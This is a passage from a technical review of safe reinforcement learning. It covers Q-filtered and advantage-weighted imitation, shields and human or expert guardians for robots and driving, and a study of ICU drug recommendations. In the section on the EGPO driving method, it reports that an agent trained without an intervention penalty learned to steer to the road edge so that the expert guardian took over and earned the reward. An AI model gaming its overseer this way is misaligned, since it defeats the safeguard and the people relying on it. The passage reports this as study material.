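
$$Q(s, a_{\text{expert}}) > Q(s, \pi(s))$$

A Q-filter imitates the expert's action only in states where the critic rates it above the actor's. A bad critic can turn off the expert's correction but can't reverse it, as it could under the TD-gated rule. The filter also reduces the expert's influence without a schedule, because imitation stops in each state once the critic rates the actor's action at least as highly as the expert's.

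The demonstrations needed some filtering. In one task, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 succeeded. When only a finished stack of three blocks earned a reward, the full method reached 99% success, compared with 1% for cloning and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The filter contributed only part of this. Without the filter, the method learned to stack three blocks more slowly, but on taller stacks the filter's effect was mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the more frequent reward they used for tall stacks made the actor less dependent on the demonstrations, and so less affected by their flaws.

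Later papers report mixed results with the filter. *SCAPE* (2021) reports that it makes learning safer, but that its abrupt switching tends to make updates oscillate, which keeps the policy from settling. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the filter with gradually reducing the expert's weight, and every run with the filter did worse. It suggests that this may be because the filter lacks a smooth transition, or because the critic's early misjudgements weaken the guidance. The second explanation is a milder form of Rosenstein and Barto's objection, since the actor loses the expert's help early in training, when it needs it most.

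*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that imitation stops only when the critic rates the actor's action as clearly better than the expert's. With a tolerance of 10% and a value of 10 for the actor's action, the policy still imitates the expert's action if that action's value is above 9. Small errors in the critic therefore don't stop the imitation, but large ones still can.

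### Where the advantage comes from

Most later methods use the same exponential weight. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage, which affects what kind of behaviour they copy.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the method of Peng and colleagues, scores a recorded action by the return that followed it minus the average return from that state. Within a single state the subtraction makes no difference, because Z(s) cancels it. But one network has to learn all the states, and without the subtraction, examples from patients with good prospects would dominate training regardless of how well their doctors chose. Removing the subtraction noticeably hurt performance in Peng and colleagues' experiments. On fixed datasets of a million steps each, AWR produced policies at least as good as the ones that generated the data.

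Weighting actions by their observed returns rewards luck. Wang and colleagues give an example with two options. The first pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. The second is clearly better, but the data contain the first twice as often. With β = 0.1, weighting by observed payoffs gives the first option a 73% share, because the occasions when it paid 1 get the largest weights. No value of β puts the second option ahead. If the weights instead come from a critic with the correct average payoffs, 0.5 and 0.9, the second option gets 96% at the same β. This matters a good deal for low-risk behaviour, because return-based weights favour a dangerous dose that happened to turn out well.

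Critic-regularised regression (CRR), Wang and colleagues' method, uses a critic to decide how strongly to imitate each recorded action. It compares the critic's value estimate, Q, for that action with the average Q of several actions drawn from the current actor. It then uses the difference either to weight the action exponentially or to keep or discard it. A more cautious option replaces the average with the highest Q among the drawn actions.

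Wang and colleagues tested CRR on fixed records from simulated control tasks. On Walker Walk, an ordinary off-policy actor-critic that nothing kept near the record scored 939, and exponential CRR scored 901. On the much harder Humanoid Run, the ordinary method scored 1, cloning scored 382, the yes-or-no filter scored 412, and exponential CRR scored 586. The yes-or-no filter did better than the exponential weight on several easier tasks.

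Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) arrived at nearly the same method, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), in the same year, and *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) treats it as equivalent to exponential CRR when learning is purely offline. AWAC has a different purpose, though. It is meant to start from recorded data and then continue learning from new experience. Methods that first build a model of the expert's behaviour have trouble when new experience is added, because the model must keep fitting a growing mixture of old and new data. AWAC needs no such model because the stored examples themselves represent the behaviour to stay close to.

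Nair and colleagues also supply some evidence against joint training. They tested AWAC on three real robot tasks, which were turning a valve, opening a drawer, and moving an object with a four-fingered hand. Each task started with previously collected data, which for the drawer consisted of 10 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a cloned policy. On all three tasks, AWAC did reasonably well after training on this data and then improved steadily, while soft actor-critic with an added cloning loss improved slowly or not at all. But the two methods performed about equally on a simulated running task. In both methods, the actor's choices also affect the critic's training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the actor's loss.

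CRR and AWAC still have a weakness in how the critic learns. The actor copies only recorded actions, but the critic learns by evaluating actions the actor would take in the next state, and some of these may be missing from the record.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed this step. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains two estimates, using only recorded actions:

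$$V(s) \leftarrow \text{upper expectile of } Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

An expectile is an average that weights values above it by τ and values below it by 1 − τ. Suppose that, of the actions recorded in a state, 60% have a value of 0, 30% have a value of 1 and 10% have a value of −1. The ordinary average, at τ = 0.5, is 0.2. The expectile is 0.43 at τ = 0.7, a typical setting, and 0.76 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded action, which is 1 in this example. The critic can thus estimate how well a good choice would do without evaluating any action that was not recorded.

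Kostrikov and colleagues estimate Q and V separately because taking an upper expectile of the outcomes themselves would make an action look good if a lucky result followed it. Q averages over outcomes, and V takes the upper expectile over actions only. The actor then learns by ordinary advantage-weighted imitation. It has no influence on the critic, so its mistakes can't corrupt the estimates used to train it.

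### Weighted imitation against a joint loss

Because IQL separates the critic from the actor, researchers can train one critic and then compare different ways of getting a policy from it. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compares AWR's weighted imitation with a joint loss, close to TD3+BC, that adds the critic's value of the policy's average action to a log-likelihood term for imitation. The comparison covers eight environments with two types of critic each, and varies how much data the critic and the actor receive. Including a third method, the study took 15,488 training runs.

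The joint loss was better than weighted imitation or about as good in 15 of the 16 settings. The size of the gap varied widely, as these averages with the IQL critic show:

| Task | Weighted imitation | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 |
| Large maze with varying goals | 51 | 58 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 |

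Park and colleagues give three likely reasons for the difference. One is that weighted imitation keeps the actor within the range of the recorded actions, while the joint loss lets it move toward actions the critic rates higher, even somewhat beyond that range. On the walker, weighted imitation did not perform strongly even when it emphasized high advantages very heavily (β = 0.01).

Exponential weights can also waste most of the data. In a batch of 1,000 examples, one with a weight of e¹⁰ carries about three quarters of the total weight if the others each have a weight of e². The actor then learns from very few examples and overfits them, which Park and colleagues observed on their smallest maze dataset. AWR caps its weights mainly to prevent sudden large updates, but the cap should also reduce this overfitting.

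The remaining reason is that the weights are never negative, so weighted imitation can lower the probability of a bad action only by raising that of a good one in the same state. With continuous measurements, each exact state usually appears in the record only once, with a single action. A flexible enough network can then raise the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones, which is ordinary cloning. The TD-gated rule could push the actor away from a bad action, but weighted imitation gave up that ability in order to protect the expert's actions from a bad critic.

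Park and colleagues conclude that nobody should use weighted imitation and that a joint loss is always preferable. This advice has strong support when the goal is to get the highest return from a record, but it goes too far when the goal is to stay close to an expert. The largest gaps between the methods came from data that exploratory policies had collected, where there was no expert worth staying close to, and the gaps on several other tasks were small. The first of the three reasons, that the joint actor can go beyond the recorded actions, is a benefit only when the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions are right. Park and colleagues also measured performance but not harmful actions, and they tuned both methods separately for each task and amount of data, which would be hard to do with patients.

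The same study also found a limit on what either method can achieve. Park and colleagues trained policies offline with IQL, let them continue learning online, and measured how far their actions were from those of a strong reference policy. In many environments, online training reduced the error only on states the policy visited itself, while the error on states like those in the record stayed flat. The policies had already learned about as much as they could from the recorded states, and a critic that selects the best recorded actions can't help much in states the record doesn't contain. On two of the tasks, a large maze with varying goals and one in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, noisier data that covered more states generally led to better results than cleaner expert data.

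Weighted imitation is still used. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists it alongside the joint loss as a way to get a policy from IQL's critic. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) combines it with IQL for robots that learn from imperfect controllers, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses IQL's advantage to guide flow policies that act in a single step. This continued use suggests that the method's simplicity is still useful, especially when the examples come from mostly competent controllers, though it doesn't refute Park and colleagues.

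### Advantage as an input

A designer can give the actor the advantage as an input instead of weighting examples by it. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) trained a policy π(a|s, Z) on all the data, good and bad, where Z is the return or advantage of the recorded action. A mediocre action is a correct example of what to do when Z is mediocre. When the policy acts, the designer sets Z high.

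The method follows from much the same trade-off between advantage and KL divergence, but the exponential factor now applies to the choice of Z. The imitation loss has no weights, so a few examples with very high advantages can't dominate it. However, the network may now ignore Z and clone the data, which Kumar and colleagues countered by letting Z act on every layer. The policy also has to extrapolate if the designer asks for an advantage higher than any in the data. In 2019 the method still performed well below the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

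RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a recent related approach. *π*0.6* (2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Training starts with demonstrations of many tasks, then adds corrections and the robot's own experience. A separate value function estimates advantages, and the model receives only a yes-or-no indicator of whether an action's advantage was high enough. Both values of the indicator occur in the training data, so setting it to "yes" at run time does not require the model to extrapolate to an unseen score.

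In the three-action example, suppose the indicator is "yes" for any advantage above −0.5. The first two actions qualify, and a policy that receives a "yes" chooses them in the expert's proportions, 67% and 33%. With a threshold of 0, only the second action qualifies, and its probability rises to 100%. An action the expert never takes has zero probability in both cases, as it does with exponential weights, at least if the network fits the data exactly.

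The threshold thus serves partly the same purpose as β in weighted imitation. Earlier work kept the threshold at zero and adjusted the policy when it acted, by amplifying the indicator's effect on the choice of action. Physical Intelligence's researchers warn that strong amplification can drive the robot to the extremes of its available actions and make it behave aggressively.

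## The case for a separate guardian beside the actor

Joint training and weighted imitation both build caution into the actor. But the actor may not be very cautious early in training, and even a trained actor can choose bad actions in states its data did not cover. The alternative is to let the actor pursue reward while a separate guardian changes or blocks its actions before they take effect.

The best argument for a separate guardian is that it can enforce a firm limit. In the earlier example, a faulty critic pulled the joint actor from the expert's action of 1 to 5. A guardian that allows the action to differ from the expert's by at most 1 would hold it to 2, however wrong the critic was. It would also allow an action of 2 when the critic was right, whereas a supervised weight heavy enough to give the same protection would allow only 1.25.

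The limit applies from the first step of training, when the actor is at its worst. Engineers can also check the limit without understanding the actor's neural network, and they can often keep the same guardian when they replace the actor.

### Four guardians for a walking robot

Benbrahim and Franklin (1997), in *Biped Dynamic Walking Using Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-legged robot with six motorised joints. The robot pushed a cart, similar to a baby walker, that kept it from falling sideways but did not help it balance from front to back.

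The actor, which they call the central controller, was a small neural network that set a target angle for each joint. Its only inputs were the time, the step length and the walking period. It had no information about whether the robot was leaning or sinking, so on its own it could only repeat a walking pattern. Four guardians each monitored one requirement:

| Guardian | What it monitored | Joints it could move | How it evaluated the walk |
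|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | Lean of the body | Both hips and the supporting ankle | Learned critic |
| Body height | Height of the body | The supporting knee | Learned critic |
| Step height | Whether the free foot hit an imaginary obstacle on the floor | None | −1 for a hit, otherwise 0 |
| Energy | Total energy used | None | Penalty in proportion to the energy |

The posture guardian acted only when the body leaned by more than 9 degrees, and the height guardian only when the body was more than 2 cm from its recent average height. Otherwise, the robot followed the central controller's commands alone. When a guardian acted, the robot averaged its command with the central controller's and added random noise for exploration. For example, if the central controller set a hip to 10 degrees and the posture guardian set it to 20, the target was 15 degrees before the noise.

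The central controller's evaluation signal combined the guardians' evaluations, with the step and energy guardians contributing less than 5%. The controller also learned from their corrections through the TD-gated rule described earlier, so a correction that worked gradually became part of the walking pattern. Benbrahim and Franklin point out that the rule becomes ordinary supervised learning when one perfect guardian has full control and there is no noise.

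Benbrahim and Franklin pre-trained the posture guardian in simulation, with two simpler controllers as its teachers, and they pre-trained the central controller too. During walking, the posture guardian, the height guardian and the central controller all learned by the same equations, and the guardians' corrections taught the central controller throughout. The step and energy guardians used fixed formulas and did not learn. Later accounts sometimes describe all these guardians as pre-trained controllers that learned apart from the actor, which is only partly right.

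In simulation, the robot learned to walk after about five hours of practice. With the networks trained in simulation, the real robot stayed up for less than three seconds on average. Benbrahim and Franklin then added a cruder posture controller, which applied an all-or-nothing correction at the hips when the robot leaned more than 18 degrees. With this help, the robot learned to walk in about three hours, plus roughly three more hours lost to failures. It took steps of about 10 cm and was unreliable with longer or faster ones. The guardians made learning on a real robot practical, but they did not prevent falls.

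The posture guardian acted almost 100% of the time at first and about 15% of the time once the robot had learned most of the task. Benbrahim and Franklin did not expect this figure to reach zero, because the robot would then be walking without any information about its balance.

### Blend, replace, block or project

Guardians differ most in what they do with an action they don't accept. Suppose an actor proposes 18 units of insulin, the doctor would give 10, and the guardian's limit for this patient is 12.

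| Type of guardian | What it does | Dose the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | Averages the actor's action with the expert's | 14 |
| Replace | Uses the expert's action | 10 |
| Block | Makes the actor choose among the permitted actions | Any dose up to 12 |
| Project | Uses the permitted action nearest to the actor's | 12 |

Blending is the weakest protection because the averaged action can still break the limit, as it does here. This can happen with Benbrahim and Franklin's averaging, and with Rosenstein and Barto's blended action unless the supervisor has full control.

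Blending can also combine two safe actions into a dangerous one, just as training with squared error can when experts disagree. If the actor swerves left around an obstacle and the guardian swerves right, the average goes straight into it. Averaging is reliably safe only if the set of safe actions is *convex*, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. This is true of doses below a limit but not of routes around an obstacle. Benbrahim and Franklin's robot probably avoided the worst of this problem because a forward lean needs correction in only one direction.

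The remedy is to let only one component determine each action instead of averaging. Replacing, blocking and projecting actions all do this, but they require a way to tell which actions to accept.

### Computing the limits in advance

*Shielding* derives the limits from a formal statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment can behave. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner has to reduce energy use, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand.

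The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows and the controller responds. Solving the game identifies every state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

For the tank, this means the valve can't open when the level is above 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain during the next three seconds with the valve closed. A learner that relied on penalties would have to overflow some tanks, real or simulated, to find these limits.

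Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the system safe and forbids only actions that could lead to a violation under the model. The proof holds for any actor, however badly trained. The model can also be much simpler than the real system. The tank's model, for example, needs only ranges for the flows and leaves out energy. But the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate. An unmodelled leak of 2 litres per second could empty the tank even if the shield worked as designed.

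A blocking shield gives the actor a list of safe actions to choose from. A replacing shield checks the action the actor has chosen and substitutes a safe one if necessary, so it can protect even a policy that has stopped learning. The actor can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

When a shield replaces an action the actor proposed, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the original proposal or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Punishment teaches the actor to avoid unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that it will. With the substitute's reward, the actor isn't penalized for unsafe proposals, so it may keep making them. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

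### An expert who takes over

Traffic is much harder to model formally than a water tank. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an expert's judgement instead of a formal model. Its method, EGPO, has a guardian made up of an expert driving policy and a switch. The actor's action takes effect if the expert's probability of choosing it is at least a threshold η. Otherwise, the expert's action replaces it.

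They also derive a limit on the risk during training:

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K\right)$$

The risk is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later ones discounted by γ. The expert's chance of an unsafe action at any step is at most ε, and K measures how wide a range of actions the switch can allow in one state. When the expert drives alone, the risk is at most ε/(1 − γ), so the bracket is the factor by which this bound grows when the actor shares control. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bracket is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120. A stricter switch lowers this factor but leaves the actor less room to explore.

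The proof also assumes that the actor's probability of an action never exceeds 1. This is true when the actor chooses among separate options, but steering is continuous, and a probability density can be much higher than 1. An actor could concentrate on a narrow range of unsafe steering angles that the expert uses only occasionally, and all of them could pass the switch. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem in the case of driving.

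Peng and colleagues trained EGPO on 100 simulated road scenes and tested it on 50 new ones. The expert was itself a policy that they had trained for a long time with reinforcement learning and extra penalties for dangerous actions. With the guardian on, there were almost no collisions during training. The tests were without the guardian:

| Method | Drives that reached the destination | Collisions per drive |
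|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Soft actor-critic with a penalty for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |
| Soft actor-critic with a limit on collisions | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

Cloning had the fewest collisions, but it drove at an average of 15 km/h, against 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

These results depend on penalising the actor for needing the guardian. Without the penalty, the actor learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the expert then took over and earned the reward. When Peng and colleagues tested that actor alone, it never reached the destination. EGPO therefore trains a second critic to predict how many interventions will follow an action, and increases the penalty whenever interventions exceed 20 per drive.

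An off-policy critic should partly protect against this behaviour, because it values the state after a mistake by what the actor would do next, not by what the expert did. EGPO uses such a critic, but it wasn't enough. This is probably because the actor's own next action never takes effect when the expert takes over, so the critic's estimate of its value isn't based on an observed result.

In another test, EGPO's actor trained with the driving reward set to zero throughout and still reached its destination on 79% of test drives. Much of what the actor learns therefore comes from the guardian, which complicates the idea of an actor left free to seek reward.

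In a small trial with one human guardian and one road map, EGPO reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, with about 6 total collisions in training. Soft actor-critic with a limit on collisions reached 94%, but took 185,000 steps and had about 450 collisions. A policy cloned from 15,000 steps of the person's own driving never succeeded. The trial provides limited evidence, but the difference in training collisions is very large.

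Human takeover has since worked on real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person watches a robot arm practise and can take control with a hand-held device called a SpaceMouse. The tasks include fitting a timing belt, assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The reward comes from a classifier that recognises when the task is complete, so the robot gets no credit for partial progress.

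HIL-SERL keeps the actor closer to pure reward-seeking than EGPO does. Half of each training batch comes from a store that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other half comes from practice on the robot. All of this data trains the critic, but the actor has no imitation loss. It learns only to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for varied actions. Human corrections therefore affect the actor through the critic.

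After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. Their average success rate was about double that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues consider the human corrections crucial for the harder tasks. In tasks that involved contact, a low-level controller provided another safeguard besides the human by limiting the commands that reached the arm, which made random exploration less dangerous.

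HIL-SERL is still a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with a method whose critic is shaped around the human's corrections. The comparison covers five real-robot tasks and measures how often each method succeeds and how much human intervention it needs. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes newer systems that use human interventions to fine-tune vision-language-action models.

### Projection and the critic's blind spot

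A human guardian is expensive and can be slow to react. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, automate the job with a rule that classifies each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. Their system, RLPD-GX, lets the actor propose anything and then carries out the nearest permitted action:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2$$

Here a is the proposed action and A_safe(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s. Cai and colleagues argue that a separate guardian avoids the problem of putting reward and safety in one objective, where the two can pull the actor in opposite directions and destabilise training.

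The guardian also affects how the critic learns. A critic normally estimates the value of the next state by averaging over the actions the actor might take there. Suppose the actor gives a probability of 0.5 to an action the guardian forbids, and the critic wrongly values that action at 10. Two permitted actions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2 and 1. The ordinary average is 5.8, of which 5 comes from the forbidden action. RLPD-GX leaves out that action and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an average of 1.6. Cai and colleagues call this a *guarded backup*.

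Experiments with RLPD-GX suggest that the way the critic is updated matters a great deal. They compared RLPD-GX with a soft actor-critic that used the same projection but ordinary critic updates. The simpler system improved at first, but then its scores collapsed and its TD errors kept growing. It still went about as long as RLPD-GX before its first safety violation, so a guardian can keep actions within the rules even when learning becomes unstable.

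On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, limited to 100,000 steps of play in each, RLPD-GX had an average score of 3.02, where 1 is human performance. The best of the other methods scored 2.69, and RLPD, which RLPD-GX builds on, scored 2.07. In a separate test on six games, removing the guardian lowered the score in every game, for example from 286 to 172 in Amidar. In Qbert and Breakout, removing only the guarded backup lowered the score slightly more than removing the whole guardian.

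These numbers call for some caution because the paper is a preprint with two unfinished figure captions, and it gives two different scores for the same method on the game Seaquest, 7,245 in one table and 3,062 in another. Atari controls are also separate button presses, so "nearest" has no obvious meaning for them, and breaking a rule in a video game involves little danger.

The design also leaves a gap in what the critic learns. RLPD-GX stores the action that took effect instead of the actor's proposal, and the guarded backup excludes forbidden actions, so the critic learns a forbidden action's value only if the offline data includes it. The actor's update still uses its raw proposals, which may be forbidden, and moves towards those the critic rates highest.

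For example, suppose the limit is 12 units of insulin and the best dose is 8, but the critic wrongly extrapolates that it is 30. The actor moves to 30, which the limit reduces to 12 every time. The critic learns that 12 is mediocre but has no data on 30, so the actor may stay there. Small random variations around 30 are also reduced to 12, so the actor never tries 8. As long as this continues, the patient's dose is within the limit but worse than necessary.

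Cai and colleagues prove that guarded updates converge on a single set of values. They prove this for updates to the value of every action in every state, including forbidden actions, but the stored experience contains only permitted actions from the robot's or player's own practice. The proof also covers only the critic's values, not the actor's training.

Other guardian designs partly address this problem. Either of Alshiekh and colleagues' rules for replaced actions would help, because a proposed dose of 30 would receive either a penalty or the mediocre result of a dose of 12, and the critic would stop favouring it. In states where the expert took over, EGPO lowers the critic's value for the actor's own actions and raises it for the expert's. However, leaving this out reduced success only from 85% to 80%, which is within the variation between runs. A human guardian who waits until something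 starts to go wrong lets the robot carry out some of its bad moves, which gives the critic direct evidence about them but increases the risk.

### When the rule is wrong

Projection can still produce a dangerous action if the guardian's rule is wrong. If a patient has not eaten, the true limit might be 4 units, and a guardian with a limit of 12 would reduce a proposed dose of 18 to 12, which would still be dangerous. Projection makes such errors more serious because it always moves a forbidden proposal to the edge of the permitted range, where a small mistake in the rule matters most. In this case, it would be safer to replace the proposal with the dose a competent doctor would choose.

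A rule that corrects each action properly can also produce a bad sequence. Suppose a rule requires a car approaching an obstacle to steer at least 10 degrees to the left or right. If the actor wavers between 1 degree left and 1 degree right, the rule would change its actions to 10 degrees left, then 10 right, then 10 left again, and the car would weave into the obstacle. A shield would prevent this by looking further ahead and forbidding any action after which the obstacle might become unavoidable, but it needs a model of how the car moves.

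An experiment with EGPO gives some evidence that good rules are hard to write. Peng and colleagues replaced EGPO's switch with a simple rule that called in the expert whenever the car was too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Success on the test roads fell from 85% to 57%. They conclude that it is hard to list rules for every dangerous situation.

Supporters of guardians can reply that a rule about disasters is much easier to write than a complete description of good driving or good medicine. The rule can include a safety margin, such as a limit of 8 units where 12 is probably safe, although the margin will also forbid some good actions. A guardian that relies on an expert's judgement doesn't need a written rule, but it is subject to the expert's mistakes. When Peng and colleagues trained EGPO with experts that succeeded on only 60% or 30% of test drives, training involved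 more collisions and the actor earned a lower return.

### When the guardian is gone

An actor that has always had a guardian may be dangerous without one. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces unsafe actions must stay on, and Benbrahim and Franklin's central controller had no balance information, so it could not take over from its posture guardian. RLPD-GX's training gives the actor no direct incentive to keep its proposals within the permitted set. EGPO does train its actor for independence, but even that actor went from almost no collisions when the guardian was present to 0.56 per drive without it.

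One reply is that there is often no need to remove the guardian. People leave the safety valve on a boiler however well the boiler runs, and a shield for a water tank takes very little computation to keep running. This reply works well when the guardian is a program, but it is less convincing when the guardian is a person, who has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

Another reply is to phase the guardian out as the actor becomes safer. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a guide in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns to explore widely while keeping unsafe behaviour below a limit. It has no information about the eventual task, so one guide can help train actors for many tasks. When the real task begins, the guide collects the first experience. A second policy,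 the student, then learns the task from rewards while imitating the guide, and the guide's influence fades as the student becomes reliable.

Yang and colleagues report that students learned faster this way than by starting from scratch or adapting a pre-trained policy, and stayed within the safety limit. The limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, so it permits a few unsafe actions. Their guarantee for the guide also requires the training environment to reproduce everything about the real one that affects safety.

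The student can eventually do without the guide because its training includes an imitation term. EGPO's actor also learned directly from its guardian's interventions. In both cases, a second training signal prepared the actor to act without help, so these designs are close to joint training.

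## Joint actor or separate guardian: the test on hospital records

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018) compared a joint actor with a guardian design, using the records of intensive-care patients. The joint system, SRL-RNN, chose drugs closer to the doctors' prescriptions and had a lower estimated mortality. The first result is fairly solid, but the second is much less trustworthy because of the way deaths were estimated.

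Wang and colleagues make the familiar argument for joint training, that each signal makes up for the other's weaknesses. They accept that a guardian design also uses both signals, but in the design they describe, the guardian trains on expert actions beforehand, and the system then acts on a weighted sum of the guardian's output and the actor's. They object that neither signal can improve what the system learns from the other, and that such designs need many more expert examples.

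The objection applies to a guardian that only blends its output with the actor's, which is the version Wang and colleagues tested. But some earlier systems also learned from the guardian. Rosenstein and Barto's actor learned directly from its supervisor's actions, and Benbrahim and Franklin's guardians trained the central controller as the robot walked.

### How SRL-RNN chooses drugs

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Wang and colleagues used 22,865 adult admissions, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The state combines a patient's diagnoses, eight personal details such as age and weight, and measurements such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output. Each day's action is a yes or no for each of 1,000 drugs or, in a coarser version, each of 180 drug categories. Neither version includes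 the dose.

The reward is +15 if the patient survives, −15 if the patient dies, and 0 on all other days. The critic must therefore estimate the effect of every drug on every day of a stay from a single outcome.

SRL-RNN has three connected networks. The first is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a patient's daily measurements in order and keeps a running summary, because one day's measurements don't show whether the patient is recovering or getting worse. The second, the actor, turns the summary into a probability for each drug. The third, the critic, estimates the return for a given summary and set of drugs.

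With 1,000 yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prescriptions, far too many for the critic to score one by one. The actor therefore uses the critic's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each drug's probability to increase the estimated return. The joint objective weights this gradient by 1 − w and the supervised signal by w.

The supervised signal is cross-entropy, but in a different form from the one for choosing a single option. Each drug is a question of its own, and the loss averages over all K drugs:

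$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\hat a_k \log p_k + (1-\hat a_k)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

Here p_k is the actor's probability for drug k, and â_k is 1 if the doctor prescribed the drug and 0 if not. If the actor gives a drug a probability of 0.1, that drug adds 2.30 to the sum when the doctor prescribed it and 0.11 when the doctor did not.

This loss weights every drug equally, so leaving out a drug that keeps a patient alive raises the loss no more than leaving out a vitamin, and adding a dangerous drug raises it no more than adding a harmless one. The critic has to learn these differences from patient survival alone.

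### The results for exact drugs

Wang and colleagues measured closeness to doctors by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten drugs that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. These are the results for the main systems that prescribed day by day:

| System | Signals it learns from | Estimated mortality | Overlap with doctors |
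|---|---|---|---|
| SRL-RNN | Both, in one actor | 0.157 | 0.409 |
| Guardian design | Expert actions for the guardian, rewards for the actor | 0.202 | 0.363 |
| SD3Q | Both, with the supervised signal correcting the critic | 0.201 | 0.143 |
| Reward-LSTM | Both, with values from a simpler critic trained beforehand | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Basic-LSTM | Expert actions only | 0.221 | 0.376 |
| D3Q | Rewards only | 0.212 | 0.064 |

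If the model's and the doctor's drug lists were equally long, SRL-RNN would share about 58% of its drugs with the doctor, the guardian design 53% and D3Q 12%. The D3Q result is strong evidence that a learner trained only on rewards can end up far from medical practice. The result is also easy to trust, because counting matching drugs doesn't require estimating what would have happened to a patient.

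Wang and colleagues claim that SRL-RNN reduces estimated mortality by up to 4.4%. That figure matches the gap in percentage points between SRL-RNN and SD3Q, the system with the next lowest estimate, and is not a comparison with the doctors.

Supervised weights (w) of 0.5 and 0.6 gave both the lowest estimated mortality and the highest overlap with doctors' prescriptions. The overlap result is surprising because one would expect agreement with doctors to keep rising as w approaches 1. SRL-RNN also had more overlap than Basic-LSTM, which trained only on doctors' prescriptions. The rewards may have kept SRL-RNN from overfitting the training prescriptions. But the difference may come from differences between the networks or from chance, and the published results include no margins of error.

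### How a mortality rate came from the critic

No patient received SRL-RNN's prescriptions. Wang and colleagues estimated mortality in four steps:

1. They took the critic's Q-values for the test admissions and sorted them into narrow intervals.
2. If a patient died in hospital, they marked every Q-value from that admission as a death.
3. They calculated the share of deaths in each interval, which gave a curve linking Q-values to mortality.
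4. They took each policy's expected Q-value and read its mortality off the curve.

The deaths in the second and third steps are real, but they followed treatments that doctors chose. The fourth step relies on the critic's value estimates for prescriptions, many of which no doctor gave, so it is vulnerable to extrapolation error. The actor was also trained to increase those estimates.

A rough calculation suggests that a small error in the critic could account for the whole difference in estimated mortality between SRL-RNN (0.157) and the guardian (0.202). If the critic were accurate and rewards were not discounted, a mortality of m would correspond to a value of 15(1 − 2m), which is 10.3 for SRL-RNN and 8.9 for the guardian. Overrating SRL-RNN's prescriptions by about 1.4, on a scale from −15 to 15, would therefore produce the difference even if they saved no additional patients.

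Another problem with the curve is that a high Q-value partly reflects that a patient was less ill to begin with and would have had a good chance under many treatments. If a new prescription raises the Q-value of a very sick patient, the method gives that patient the death rate of healthier people. Wang and colleagues also plotted separate curves for SRL-RNN, Reward-LSTM and Basic-LSTM, so two equally good policies could get different mortality figures.

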